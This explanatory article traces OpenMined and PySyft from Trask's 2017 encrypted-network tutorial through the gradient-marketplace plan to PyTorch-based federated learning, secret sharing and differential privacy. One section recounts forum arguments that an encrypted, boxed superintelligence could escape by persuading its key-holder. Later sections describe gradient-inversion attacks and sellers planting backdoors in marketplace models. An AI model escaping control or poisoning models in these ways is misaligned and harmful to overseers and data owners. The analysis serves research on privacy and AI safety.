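# The Origins of OpenMined and PySyft

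## Andrew Trask's encrypted neural network and the founding of OpenMined in 2017

OpenMined is an open-source community that Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, started in 2017. Its members write free software that lets people train AI models on data they cannot see. Their main product is PySyft, a Python library. PySyft began as a homomorphic encryption library, and the version built on the PyTorch framework came later. OpenMined is now also a US non-profit foundation.

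The project grew out of "Building Safe A.I.", a blog post Trask published on 17 March 2017. The post was a tutorial on training a neural network while keeping its inner workings encrypted. Trask presented this mainly as a way to keep a very powerful AI under human control. The community that followed took up its other intended benefit, privacy.

### Learning from data that stay where they are

A neural network turns an input into a prediction by multiplying and adding. Training changes the numbers it multiplies by, called weights. At first the predictions are more or less random. After each prediction, the training program compares it with the right answer and works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error. The list of those changes is called the gradient. The program applies the changes and repeats the process with the next example, often millions of times.

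Training usually happens in one place, so somebody has to collect the data there first. In federated learning, the developer sends the model to each data holder, who computes an update locally and sends back only that update. *OpenMined Introduction*, a blog post from October 2017, gives the example of a company, AI Inc., that sends a model to Joe, Jane and Jack and receives gradients in return. But AI Inc. may be able to reconstruct Joe's data from the gradients, and Joe may steal the model.

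Homomorphic encryption is aimed at problems of this kind. It lets anyone do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, a person without the key can add an encrypted 5 to an encrypted 2 and get an encrypted 7, without learning any of the three numbers.

Secret sharing does something similar by splitting a number into random-looking pieces. To share 6 between two people, its owner picks a random number below 101, say 40, for the first person and gives the second 67. The two shares add up to 107, which leaves 6 after division by 101 (arithmetic "modulo 101"). Either share alone could belong to any number from 0 to 100. Suppose 7 is then shared in the same way, as 90 and 18. The first person adds 40 and 90 to get 130, which is 29 modulo 101, and the second adds 67 and 18 to get 85. Together 29 and 85 make 114, which is 13 modulo 101, the correct sum, and neither person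 has seen the 6 or the 7. Secret sharing is a standard tool of secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The parties can uncover the hidden numbers if they secretly pool their shares.

A correct result can still give something away. If a clinic publishes the total age of its patients on Monday and again on Tuesday, after one patient has joined, subtraction reveals that patient's age. Differential privacy is the remedy: it adds calibrated noise, so that a result depends only slightly on any one person's data. A number written ε sets how slightly, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. (*OpenMined Introduction* applies the name to the theft of data or models, which is a mistake.)

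### An encrypted network, trained on readable data

Trask was well placed to write a popular tutorial. A conference biography (O'Reilly, 2018) lists a deep learning textbook, a teaching post on a Udacity course and the blog "i am trask". In *Interview with Deep Learning Researcher and Leader of OpenMined* (Bhutani, 2018), Trask advised beginners to write blog posts with short scripts that use only Python's basic numerical library, and to explain every line, an approach that "Building Safe A.I." also follows.

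Earlier work on encrypted machine learning, such as the CryptoNets system, had mostly encrypted the data. Trask (2017) instead encrypted the network's weights and left the training data readable. He did this because a network can learn from several people's encrypted data only if they all use the same key, and the result is useless to anyone without that key. If the network is encrypted instead, its owner can send it to party A, who trains it on A's own data and sends it back. The owner then decrypts it, encrypts it again under a new key and sends it to party B. A and B never get a usable copy of the model, and their data stay with them.

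That protects the model better than it protects the data. The owner can decrypt the weights A returns and compare them with the ones sent out, and the difference is roughly the sum of A's gradients. *OpenMined Introduction* raised this concern, that a dataset could be recreated by calculating backwards, and added that encryption could make the problem worse because Joe cannot inspect an encrypted model for tricks.

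Trask wanted an encryption scheme that worked on whole numbers. Fully homomorphic schemes, which date from Craig Gentry's 2009 breakthrough and can run any computation, were far too slow. Trask thought that one of two faster but more limited schemes, YASHE or FV, would probably be best, but he chose a simpler one, "Efficient Integer Vector Homomorphic Encryption", to keep the tutorial easy to follow.

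The idea survives being shrunk to single numbers, although the shrunken version offers no security at all: anyone who knew what two of the ciphertexts stood for could estimate the rest. Let x be the number to hide, S the secret key, w a weighting factor and e a little random noise. The ciphertext is

c = (wx + e) / S

and to decrypt, the key-holder computes Sc/w and rounds to the nearest whole number. Take w = 16, S = 4 and e = 3. Then 5 becomes (80 + 3)/4 = 20.75, and 2 becomes (32 + 3)/4 = 8.75. Someone without the key can add the ciphertexts and get 29.5. The key-holder works out 4 × 29.5 / 16 = 7.375, which rounds to 7.

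The surplus 0.375 is the noise, two lots of 3 divided by 16. Now add an encrypted 0, which ought to change nothing. With the same noise its ciphertext is 3/4 = 0.75, the total rises to 30.25, and decryption gives 7.5625, which rounds to 8. The answer is wrong because the noise has reached 9, and rounding can absorb only noise below half of w, which is 8. A bigger w makes room for more operations, but Trask warned that too big a w is likely to corrupt the data as well. (The Python code in the post chops off the fraction instead of rounding, so there positive noise would do no harm until it reached 16.)

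In the full scheme, x and c are lists of numbers and S is a matrix, or grid of numbers. If S is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, then the ciphertext is just the message scaled up with some noise added, and a few examples would be enough to break the encryption. The scheme therefore uses "key switching", in which another matrix, M, converts a message from that trivial key to a random secret one. M lets anyone encrypt messages but not decrypt them, so it serves as the public key.

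Trask called the scheme "possibly less secure" than the alternatives, and the tutorial's code is weaker still. For a list of four numbers, the secret part of the key is four digits between 0 and 9, so an attacker needs at most ten thousand guesses to find it. The line that should add noise during key switching rounds a random fraction below 1 down to a whole number, so the noise is always 0. Trask did describe the code as toy-ish, and these flaws matter little in a lesson, but they would be serious for anyone who used it to protect a real model.

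A network also needs operations that the scheme lacks. One is the sigmoid, a curve that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can stand for a probability. Its formula, 1/(1 + e^−x), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…, contains an exponential, and the scheme can only add and multiply. Trask replaced it with the start of its Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates the curve:

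1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480

Trask judged the first four terms very close to the sigmoid over a relatively large range. They are very close at x = 1 (0.7313 against a true 0.7311) and passable at x = 2 (0.900 against 0.881). At x = 3, the sigmoid gives 0.95 but the approximation gives 1.19, which is not a valid probability. The approximation therefore works as long as the totals inside the network stay small.

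Decimals were the other obstacle, since the scheme handles only integers. Trask converted them to integers by multiplying them by a fixed factor. With a factor of 1,000, 0.2 × 0.5 becomes 200 × 500 = 100,000. Because both numbers were scaled, the result must be divided by 1,000 twice, which gives 0.1. Some operations remained awkward. For example, multiplying two lists element by element was "surprisingly inefficient".

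Trask built two demonstrations. One trained a network on XOR, a simple function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The inputs were unencrypted, while the weights, error and predictions stayed encrypted. The other trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The program decrypted each prediction only so that Trask could watch its progress, and the running score rose from 65.3% after 101 reviews to 75.6% after 1,042. The log stops about 4% of the way through the training set. At about two reviews a second, a single pass would have taken more than three hours.

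The 75.6% score is for the training reviews, and the log has no result for a separate test set. Before encryption began, the program had also chosen its vocabulary by counting which words went with which label in the unencrypted reviews, so part of the learning was already done. The demonstration shows that an encrypted network can learn something from unencrypted text, but not how well it would do on unseen reviews.

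Later in 2017, in IBTimes UK's *OpenMined*, Trask recommended secure multi-party computation (MPC) instead of homomorphic encryption for large networks. MPC shifts the overhead from computation to network traffic. He still recommended homomorphic encryption for small models, such as linear ones.

Encrypted networks have since become more practical, mostly for running models that are already trained. *An End-to-End Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Network* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to an ordinary network's when DistilBERT, a compact language model, classifies the sentiment of encrypted sentences. Its designers still had to limit the kind of noise that spoiled the sum above. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient UAV-Based Face Detection via Homomorphic Encryption and Edge Computing*, protect facial data captured by drone cameras while a network analyses it. Both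 projects encrypt the data, whereas Trask had encrypted the network, and neither trains a large model under encryption.

### Could a key-holder control a superintelligence?

The post opens with the fear that a superpowerful AI might choose to harm humanity, and presents encryption as a potential technical solution. An encrypted network can make only encrypted predictions. Trask argued that these presumably have no effect on the world, because nobody can understand them without the secret key, however intelligent the AI becomes. He also argued that the whole outside world would look encrypted to the AI. A human with the key could decrypt individual predictions, which Trask thought seemed safe, or unlock the AI altogether.

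Readers on LessWrong, a forum long interested in AI risk, discussed the claim in a thread titled *Building Safe A.I*. One commenter liked the demonstration but didn't think it solved the control problem. The commenter argued that a system whose answers must pass through a key-holder is an AI in a box, and that a superintelligence could probably get out by persuading the key-holder or by some less direct route nobody foresees. Someone replied that the box might hold if the AI's social skills were too stunted to persuade anyone, unless it broke its own encryption or someone foolishly gave it the key unasked.

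Another commenter objected that scrambling an AI's outputs does not address the main worry about AI, which is that it will pursue something other than what people want, rather than understand their wishes and then turn evil. The commenter conceded only that people would control which inputs the AI received. Someone replied that this was the real advantage, because an AI that cannot read its own sensors cannot tell whether an action serves its goals.

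That reply does not fit Trask's design very well. The training data are readable, and homomorphic arithmetic reproduces the ordinary calculation step by step, apart from rounding and approximation, so the encrypted network learns what an unencrypted one would. Only someone with the key can read the outputs, but the outputs are useless until someone reads them, and then the first objection applies in full.

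Another participant defended the post as a way to stop bad actors from tampering with an AI before it grows powerful, and said it was never an attempt to solve the control problem. That is a sensible use for the technique, but it is hard to read the post that way given its opening paragraphs and its closing list of applications, which includes "Controlled Superintelligence".

### From a tutorial to a community

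Technical readers found the post quickly. On 17 April, Morten Dahl (2017) credited it in *Private Deep Learning with MPC* as the inspiration for a tutorial that replaced homomorphic encryption with MPC. In his version, three parties who promise not to collude train small networks together on basic logical functions. That September, Dahl (2017) moved on to images in *Private Image Analysis with MPC* and thanked Trask and the OpenMined community.

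Meanwhile, Trask (2017) applied the idea to surveillance. *Safe crime detection*, posted on 5 June, proposed monitoring that would invade the privacy of only criminals and terrorists. According to a machine-written abstract, its prototype ran an encrypted network on a spam-detection dataset, with spam presumably standing in for crime. Work on this theme has continued. *Privacy-Centric Digital Surveillance through Homomorphic Encryption and Deep Learning*, by Unruh, Przetakiewicz and colleagues, describes an open-source platform from the German Aerospace Center that analyses surveillance data without decrypting them. Encrypting a detector does not settle who decides what it looks for.

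OpenMined appeared that summer, but no founding document gives the exact date. The business directory AI Ecosystem's *OpenMined Company* gives 1 July 2017 without evidence, and the first of the month may just be a default entry. The firmest date is 18 July, when the PySyft repository was created on GitHub, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Awa Sun Yin, who wrote about the project early on, first heard of it at a Toronto event in July, less than three months before 14 October, which places the event in the second half of the month. By 4 August, Sun Yin (2017) had publicly presented the project in *Introducing Open Mined* as a scheme for selling data securely. July 2017 is therefore a safe date for the public start, though planning must have begun earlier. The March post links to PySyft, but Trask added the link later, in a note marked as an edit.

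Early PySyft adopted the aim of the March post. OpenMined's *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*, an early introduction to the code, states the goal of letting people train encrypted models without expertise in either encryption or deep learning. Its reading list includes Dahl's first tutorial and the CryptoNets paper. OpenMined asked newcomers to read a quickstart guide, join a Slack channel, and name the projects that interested them or propose their own.

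OpenMined grew quickly. By 14 October 2017, its Slack group had 1,259 members, and 58 people had contributed to 19 repositories on GitHub, according to Sun Yin's *Why OpenMined is Becoming a Role Model for Open-Source Projects* (2017). Most members had therefore not yet contributed on GitHub, though some volunteers worked on design or communications instead of code. Sun Yin found OpenMined warmer than other communities and half-seriously credited Trask's love of emojis and the habit of celebrating every closed pull request (a proposed change to the code).

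Dahl presented OpenMined at a machine-learning meetup in Paris that December. The organisers' blog then advertised a volunteer hackathon for 13 January 2018 in more than 20 cities. Nuit Blanche's *OpenMined Hackathon in Paris Saturday* (2018) lists projects for three skill levels. Beginners would train a network on a new dataset, intermediate programmers would add a feature to the library's basic number-handling code, and advanced programmers would look for ways to make it faster.

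Joining OpenMined was sometimes uncomfortable. Théo Ryffel discovered it as a master's student in London, before he moved to Paris in April 2018. A supervisor had recommended it along with Microsoft's encryption library SEAL. In an interview with OpenMined (2019), Ryffel recalled waking up to find that the repository he had studied the day before was empty. He started with a small bug fix, then added what his own project needed.

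## The first plan: a marketplace for training AI on private data

OpenMined's first plan was a market that would pay people to train AI models on their own data. IBTimes UK reported in 2017 that OpenMined wanted large groups of people to be able to train a model together without revealing their data, and to keep ownership of the model, including access to the money it earns. Trask hoped the income might come to resemble a universal basic income.

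American healthcare was one promising field. Medical records become more valuable when combined, but hospital networks don't want to hand theirs to a rival. Patients can demand their records from any provider, so they could combine them themselves. Trask thought the biggest hurdle was convincing patients to do this, not the technology.

### Why gradients?

A start-up that wanted to train a model on MRI scans would usually buy the scans, copy them to one place, and sell hospitals access to the finished model. Ocean, another new project, was building a marketplace for data, but sellers had to give up control of what they sold. Numerai and SingularityNET traded in models, on the theory that a model useful to one party would be useful to another. OpenMined planned to trade gradients, so its supporters called it a "Gradient Marketplace".

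A gradient fits one model at one moment in its training, so it is worth little to anyone training a different model. IBTimes UK was therefore stretching the word "liquid" when it described gradients as intelligence in its "purest and most liquid form". The data owner can, however, sell the use of the data repeatedly without the data leaving the owner's machine.

### One round of training

The system had three main parts: Syft, Sonar and Mine. A data scientist would build a model with Syft, encrypt it so that the people training it couldn't steal it, and post it through Sonar with a bounty. Sonar was a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared database with no central owner). It ran on the Ethereum blockchain and held the bounty. OpenMined's *Decentralized Machine Learning Client* explains that the model was too big to store on the blockchain, so Sonar kept only a pointer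 to a copy on IPFS, a peer-to-peer file network.

A Mine is the program on a user's machine that has access to the user's data. It downloads the model, trains it on that data and returns a gradient. The data scientist tests the gradient on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. The user's pay depends on how much the model improves.

In *Open Mined* (2017), a list of questions and answers from that summer, a contributor called anoff explained that users could set a minimum reward and let their Mines choose jobs automatically. Several Mines could train at once, and the system would combine their gradients into a batch before the next group continued training from the result. A Mine that kept sending useful gradients would earn trust and face fewer checks. A fourth part, Capsule, held the keys and was the only part of the system that could decrypt anything. Sonar could request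 the decryption of particular values.

The early prototype sent models as "pickle" files, a Python format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. A malicious data scientist could have used one to take over the machine that held the private data, even if the model's weights were well encrypted. A safer file format would have fixed the problem.

In 2017 many blockchain projects raised money by selling their own digital tokens. Trask told IBTimes UK that OpenMined had no plans to do this and that its core technology was machine learning. OpenMined wanted a blockchain because it was trying to assemble "the most valuable digital asset ever", and Trask wanted "hard structures" to keep its ownership spread out.

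A smart contract can hold a bounty without a trusted middleman, but the plan still needed someone trustworthy to choose the validation set and to control Capsule. The contract can't verify that the data scientist has chosen a fair validation set, and whoever controls Capsule can read everything.

OpenMined planned trial releases on test networks for Ethereum and for Tendermint, a blockchain system meant to process transactions faster. The working demonstration ran on a mock Ethereum chain in a single computer's memory. Restarting the chain erased every transaction, according to OpenMined's instructions for Sonar.

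### From homomorphic encryption to a game engine

The first PySyft, the "Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library", was meant to supply the encrypted models. The demonstration used an existing Python package, phe, which implements the Paillier encryption scheme. Paillier can add two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one, but it can't multiply two encrypted numbers.

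That is enough for a linear model, which multiplies each encrypted weight by an unencrypted input and adds up the results. It is not enough for a two-layer network, because the second layer has to multiply its encrypted weights by the encrypted output of the first. Trask's view that homomorphic encryption suited small models therefore fit his own project's tools. He pointed out that most data scientists use small models anyway.

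He preferred MPC for large models and expected it to run fast because OpenMined could keep the number of parties sharing each secret very low. Having fewer parties reduces network traffic, but it also means fewer people have to collude to uncover the secret.

There seems to be no published measurement of the computing resources needed to train a model with the first PySyft. One question in anoff's list was how the project would get around the well-known slowness of homomorphic encryption, and nobody had answered it. The effect of encryption on model size can be calculated. With a 2,048-bit key, a Paillier ciphertext takes up 4,096 bits, while an ordinary number in a neural network takes 32. A model with a million weights would grow from 4 megabytes to 512, and every Mine would have to download it and send back a gradient of the same size. A later OpenMined post advertises encrypted classification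 of handwritten digits in under 33 milliseconds, but that figure is for predictions by an already trained model in the PyTorch version of PySyft.

OpenMined then rebuilt PySyft on Unity, an engine for making video games. Most deep-learning software ran best on Nvidia graphics chips (GPUs), through Nvidia's CUDA software, and OpenMined wanted to reach people who didn't own that hardware. Unity could compile the same code for almost any GPU. Towards Data Science's *How OpenMined uses your idle consoles to train the next generation* lists consoles, phones, old laptops and smart TVs as possible devices, and points out that consoles sit idle most of the time. This makes sense as a way to find spare computing power, but it is less convincing as a way to find private data, since few people store data such as medical records on a game console.

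In the Unity version, a data scientist typed commands into a Python notebook, which passed them to a Unity program that did the arithmetic on the GPU. By default, the notebook stopped working whenever the user clicked away from the Unity window. OpenMined's instructions for the application include a "Marketplace Mechanics" section that contains only the word "TODO".

### What a gradient gives away

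In the simplest models, gradients reveal the data used to compute them, though the plan assumed that people could sell gradients without giving away their data. Suppose a model has a single artificial neuron, which takes a patient's age, 52, and number of hospital visits, 3, multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. The gradient for each weight is an error signal multiplied by the matching input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal itself. If the error signal is 0.2, the Mine returns 10.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Anyone who can read those numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover the patient's age and number of visits.

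Recovering private data from the gradients of deeper networks takes more work. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, started with random noise in place of the private image, computed the gradient it would produce, and adjusted the noise until its gradient matched the real one. This turned the noise into a nearly perfect copy of the image. The same method recovered sentences almost word for word. The image tests used untrained networks modified to suit the attack. Adding random noise to the gradients stopped the attack only when there was enough noise to cut the model's accuracy from 76.3% to about 45%. Deleting more than a fifth of each gradient also worked and reduced accuracy less.

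Attacks have since improved, especially on text. *DAGER* (2024) recovers batches of up to 128 texts exactly, and *SOMP* (2026) handles long texts and large batches better than earlier methods. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers some of the words even when participants train only a small add-on to a language model. Attackers can also combine what leaks over several rounds of training, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). That would have mattered to OpenMined, which was considering paying users extra to train repeatedly on the same data.

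Researchers disagree about how much of this happens outside the laboratory. *SPEAR++* (2025), which presents an attack, concedes that it is "poorly understood" when such attacks are a realistic threat. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found that reconstructing images from modern, well-tuned networks is "improbable", even when the gradient comes from a single image. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, a federated-learning company, but they built a stronger attack than earlier ones so that a failure to reconstruct images would not just reflect a weak attack.

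They also give an example of the harm excessive fear can do. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the model's weights might expose patient information, and the project was not extended.

Valadi and colleagues studied only image models and assumed that whoever runs the training follows the rules. OpenMined could not assume that, because any stranger offering a bounty could supply the model. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest supplier can extract records from the training data. The supplier gives several neurons the same weights but different biases, so that some records in a large batch activate one neuron but not the next. Over several rounds, the supplier adjusts the biases until only one record does this, using a mathematical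 test to check, and can then recover that record exactly. The attack works on tables of numbers, the sort of data Trask had in mind for small models.

The attack relies on participants using the weights without checking them, and an OpenMined user could not have checked encrypted weights. It also relies on neurons that switch off below a threshold. The first PySyft's encryption could not easily compute these, so the attack would not have carried over unchanged. For a linear model, the division above would be enough whenever a gradient came from a single record.

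Users' privacy would therefore have depended heavily on what Capsule decrypted. If it decrypted only the combined gradient of many users, each person's data would have been much harder to recover. It is unclear from anoff's answers whether Capsule would also have given the data scientist individual results.

### What a gradient is worth

Paying people for how much their data improves a model can be unfair, because the payment depends on who goes first. anoff acknowledged that a model's error falls much faster at the beginning of training than near the end. Suppose Jane's and Jack's data are equally good, and either alone would cut the error by 20 points, but together they would cut it by only 25. If Jane goes first, she gets paid for 20 points and Jack for 5.

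The standard remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each person's contribution over every possible order. Jane and Jack would then get 12.5 points each. Calculating the Shapley value requires a score for every possible group of contributors. Ten people form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and thirty form more than a billion, so a real market would have to use an approximation.

Cheating was harder to deal with. Another contributor asked anoff whether someone could scrape a website and pass off many people's data as their own to earn a bigger bounty. anoff suggested that data scientists might pay more to verified profiles, but also said that miners would not be identifiable, so OpenMined would have needed a way to verify people without identifying them.

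Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz (2025), in *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces*, simulated markets of this kind. In their standard set-up, three of the ten sellers are malicious and try to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misclassify anything carrying a secret mark. Most of the filters they tested evaluate a gradient by its similarity to other gradients, which OpenMined did not plan to do. But they also used the buyer's own data to estimate how much each seller improved the model, which is close to OpenMined's method. In one market design, this estimate credited the malicious sellers with 49% of the total value, because their gradients are mostly ordinary and a validation set without the secret mark can't reveal the backdoor.

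Buyers can cheat too. In another design, a buyer who tampered with the reference gradient could get a favoured seller accepted every time, while honest sellers' acceptance rates fell to between 40% and 70%. OpenMined's data scientists would have had a similar opportunity to cheat, because they chose their own validation sets.

When honest sellers added enough noise for differential privacy at ε = 1, their acceptance rate in the same design fell from 99.7% to 51%, because the filter rejected the noise as bad data. *FL-Market* (2021) proposes a market that pays people for noise-protected gradients, at prices based on how much they say they value their privacy. *An Auction-based Marketplace for Model Trading in Federated Learning* (2024) has buyers bid for each unit of improvement instead. Song and colleagues know of no gradient marketplace operating at scale.

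### From selling gradients to controlling answers

The blockchain was still part of OpenMined's plan in January 2018. Epicenter's page for a podcast interview with Trask, which Metacast's *Andrew Trask* (2018) dates to 11 January, describes it as part of the platform. The paper on the PyTorch version of PySyft came out later that year. It is unclear exactly when OpenMined dropped the blockchain and Unity, or why.

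The idea of paying data owners has survived. *The missing layer for collective intelligence* describes OpenMined's current network, Syft, in which owners keep their data and decide who may use it, for what purpose, and under what privacy, attribution and pricing rules. Publishers and creators can earn money by letting people query their work, and owners now sell answers more often than gradients.

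OpenMined calls its larger aim "attribution-based control". OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* defines it as the ability of data owners to decide how much they contribute to each prediction an AI makes, and of users to decide which sources each prediction relies on. Federated learning and MPC protect privacy but don't provide this kind of control.

OpenMined's position paper *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) argues that addition hides what each source contributed. A total of 7 could come from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5, and the total alone doesn't show which. The same thing happens when a training program adds gradients together. This is a serious problem for the 2017 plan, although the paper does not mention it. A bounty could pay Jane once for improving a model, but her continuing share of its earnings could not reflect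 how much each later prediction depended on her data.

The proposed solution is to keep general knowledge, such as grammar, in the model's weights and leave specific facts with their owners, who can let the model look them up. The paper lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a network can separate the two kinds of knowledge, divide the specific kind by source, and combine the sources efficiently. Controlling who may query a dataset is easier, because the owner's machine can reject queries.

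## PySyft on PyTorch and the 2018 paper

In 2018 OpenMined published a version of PySyft built on PyTorch, a free deep-learning framework that many researchers already used. The date of the switch is uncertain. Théo Ryffel's story of a repository that emptied overnight, from before April 2018, may describe the changeover, but that is a guess. The new version was well advanced by November, when Ryffel, Trask and colleagues (2018) described it in *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* and thanked 117 contributors.

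OpenMined wanted to popularise privacy techniques by putting them into the tools researchers use every day. A PyTorch user could keep writing PyTorch, whereas the Unity version needed a game-engine window open beside the notebook. PyTorch also calculates gradients and runs on graphics chips, so OpenMined's volunteers no longer had to write that code themselves.

### A tensor and its pointers

A tensor is a grid of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the weights of a network. PySyft attached a chain of objects called SyftTensors to each PyTorch tensor. Each SyftTensor represented something that had happened to the data, such as a move to another machine. When the user typed an ordinary command such as "add", PySyft intercepted it and passed it down the chain.

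For data on the user's own machine, the chain has two links. The first is the tensor, and the second is a LocalTensor, which runs PyTorch's original "add" on it. The LocalTensor saves time by referring back to the tensor instead of keeping its own copy of the numbers.

In *Introduction to Federated Learning and Privacy Preservation using PySyft and PyTorch*, Chandorikar shows how PySyft moves data. The user creates the tensor [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and calls send() to pass it to a worker named Jake, a real or simulated machine that holds data and carries out commands. The whole chain goes to Jake, and the user keeps an empty tensor and a PointerTensor, which records which worker has the data and under what ID number. If the user does arithmetic with the pointer, Jake does the computation and the user gets a pointer to the result. Calling get() fetches the numbers and deletes Jake's copy.

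Pointers can also point to other pointers. If the user sends a pointer to Jake's data to a second worker, John, the user then holds a pointer to John's pointer, and the data stay with Jake.

Jake and John are virtual workers, which exist only in the memory of the user's computer. They accept the same commands as real workers, so a programmer can find mistakes before using a network. For communication over a network, PySyft offered plain network sockets and WebSockets. WebSockets let each worker run in its own browser tab.

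These parts are enough for a round of federated learning. Suppose a model has a single weight, 1, and Jake holds one example with an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6. The user sends the weight to Jake. The model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, and the gradient of the squared error is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 1.6 to 2.6. The user calls get(), receives 2.6 and sends it to John for the next step. The user never sees Jake's input or answer, but can work out the gradient from the change in the weight, so the privacy risks of sharing gradients remain.

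Chandorikar trained a small network this way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the 60,000 training images divided between Jake and John. After five passes through the data, it classified 93% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The code sent the model to a worker and back for every batch of 64 images, or 938 times per pass. The model has 397,510 weights, so at four bytes each these trips would transfer about 3 gigabytes per pass over a real network, but the workers were virtual, so the data did not have to cross one.

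### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

For encrypted computation, PySyft used SPDZ, an MPC protocol that Ivan Damgård and colleagues published in 2012. PySyft added two more kinds of link to the chain. A FixedPrecisionTensor converted decimals into whole numbers and recorded the position of the decimal point. An MPCTensor held a list of pointers, one for each secret share.

Secret-shared numbers are easy to add but harder to multiply, because the product includes terms that combine one party's share of the first number with another party's share of the second, and no single party has both. The solution, from 1991, is to prepare a "triple" in advance, consisting of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. The parties receive shares of all three numbers without learning the numbers themselves.

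Take a = 3, b = 5 and c = 15, and suppose the parties want to multiply x = 6 by y = 7. They subtract their shares of a from their shares of x, and their shares of b from their shares of y, and reveal only the differences, d = 6 − 3 = 3 and e = 7 − 5 = 2. Since x is d + a and y is e + b,

xy = de + db + ea + c = 6 + 15 + 6 + 15 = 42

Every party knows d and e, so each can compute its share of every term. Only the first party adds de, because the sum must include it just once. Here is the whole calculation for two parties, modulo 101.

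| | x | y | a | b | c | d | e | xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party's share | 40 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| Second party's share | 67 | 18 | 94 | 46 | 36 | 74 | 73 | 59 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 42 |

Revealing d = 3 gives away nothing about x, because x could still be any number from 0 to 100, depending on a. But the parties must discard the triple afterwards, because if they used the same a to hide two different numbers, anyone could subtract one d from the other and learn how far apart the numbers were.

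Damgård and colleagues designed SPDZ so that the parties make the triples together. PySyft's tutorials instead used a "crypto provider", a machine that makes the triples and that everyone has to trust. The provider knows a, so if either party tells it d, it can add a and d to recover x. In Chandorikar's tutorial, the provider is the user's own machine.

SPDZ handles addition and multiplication, but many modern networks also use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each patch of an image. Both require comparisons, which are awkward to do on shares. Ryffel and colleagues replaced ReLU with an approximate sigmoid and took averages instead of maximums. Later versions of PySyft added SecureNN, a protocol that can handle ReLU.

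The 2018 version did not check that the parties behaved honestly. In the table above, the second party could report 60 instead of 59, and the answer would be 43 without anyone noticing. SPDZ defends against this with a secret tag that must match each shared value, but Ryffel and colleagues left that for later. Their system therefore suited "honest-but-curious" parties, who follow the rules but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. This assumption may be fair for a group of hospitals with a contract, but it is a poor one for the strangers OpenMined had hoped to bring together in its marketplace.

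### Adding noise where the data are

Encryption hides the data during training, but the finished model can still reveal some of it. Ryffel and colleagues therefore included differential privacy, using a method that Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. At each step, PySyft picks a worker at random and draws a small sample of its data. The worker computes the gradient, clips it and adds random noise before sending it back.

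Clipping limits how much any gradient can change the model. For example, the gradient (3, 4) has a length of 5. If the limit is 1, the worker shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction. The worker can then set the amount of noise based on the limit, because no record's gradient can exceed it. A program called the privacy accountant adds up the privacy lost over all the steps.

Because the noise is added on the remote worker, the user never receives a clean gradient. This improved on the marketplace plan, in which users' privacy had depended on what Capsule chose to decrypt. But Ryffel and colleagues overstated the protection when they wrote that the protected gradients "cannot disclose information about the dataset", because differential privacy only limits what leaks. At ε = 0.5, any given result can be at most about 1.65 times as likely with a person's record as without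 it, plus an allowance, δ, which they set at 0.00001. At ε = 4, the ratio can be as high as about 55.

The paper's privacy accounting may also be flawed. Part of the protection comes from sampling, because a record that isn't in the sample can't affect that step. The accountant was designed for samples drawn from the whole dataset. Suppose ten hospitals hold 100 records each and a step uses ten records. If the sample were drawn from all the hospitals together, each record would have a 1% chance of selection. But PySyft chooses one hospital first, and the user knows which one replied, so each of that hospital's records has a 10% chance. Each hospital takes part in fewer steps, but under this kind of accounting that doesn't fully offset the higher chance of selection. Ryffel and colleagues did not say whether they corrected for this. If they didn't, the true values of ε were higher than the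 ones they reported.

### What the experiments measured

The new version was slow. Ryffel and colleagues trained a network to predict house prices from Boston Housing, a small standard dataset. Ten passes took 0.22 seconds in plain PyTorch, 10.1 seconds in PySyft with virtual workers (46 times as long) and 14.6 seconds with WebSocket workers (66 times as long). The WebSocket workers were tabs on one computer, so none of the times includes the delays of a real network. Differential privacy added about 50% to the time per batch. Ryffel and colleagues attributed part of the slowness to PySyft being written purely in Python, and said they had not yet worked on efficiency.

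They then measured how much differential privacy reduced accuracy on the Boston Housing dataset and the Pima Indian Diabetes dataset, which has 768 rows and eight measurements per person.

| ε | Boston Housing: mean squared error | Pima diabetes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.4 | 60.6% |
| 1 | 29.2 | 64.2% |
| 2 | 28.5 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 28.6 | 67.1% |
| No privacy | 23.7 | 70.3% |

The housing result is respectable. Prices in that dataset are in thousands of dollars, so a mean squared error of 29.4 means predictions were typically off by about $5,400, compared with $4,900 without privacy. Always guessing the average price would give a mean squared error of about 84. Relaxing ε from 0.5 to 4 hardly reduced the error, which suggests that clipping, or the slower learning that Ryffel and colleagues observed, raised the error more than the noise did.

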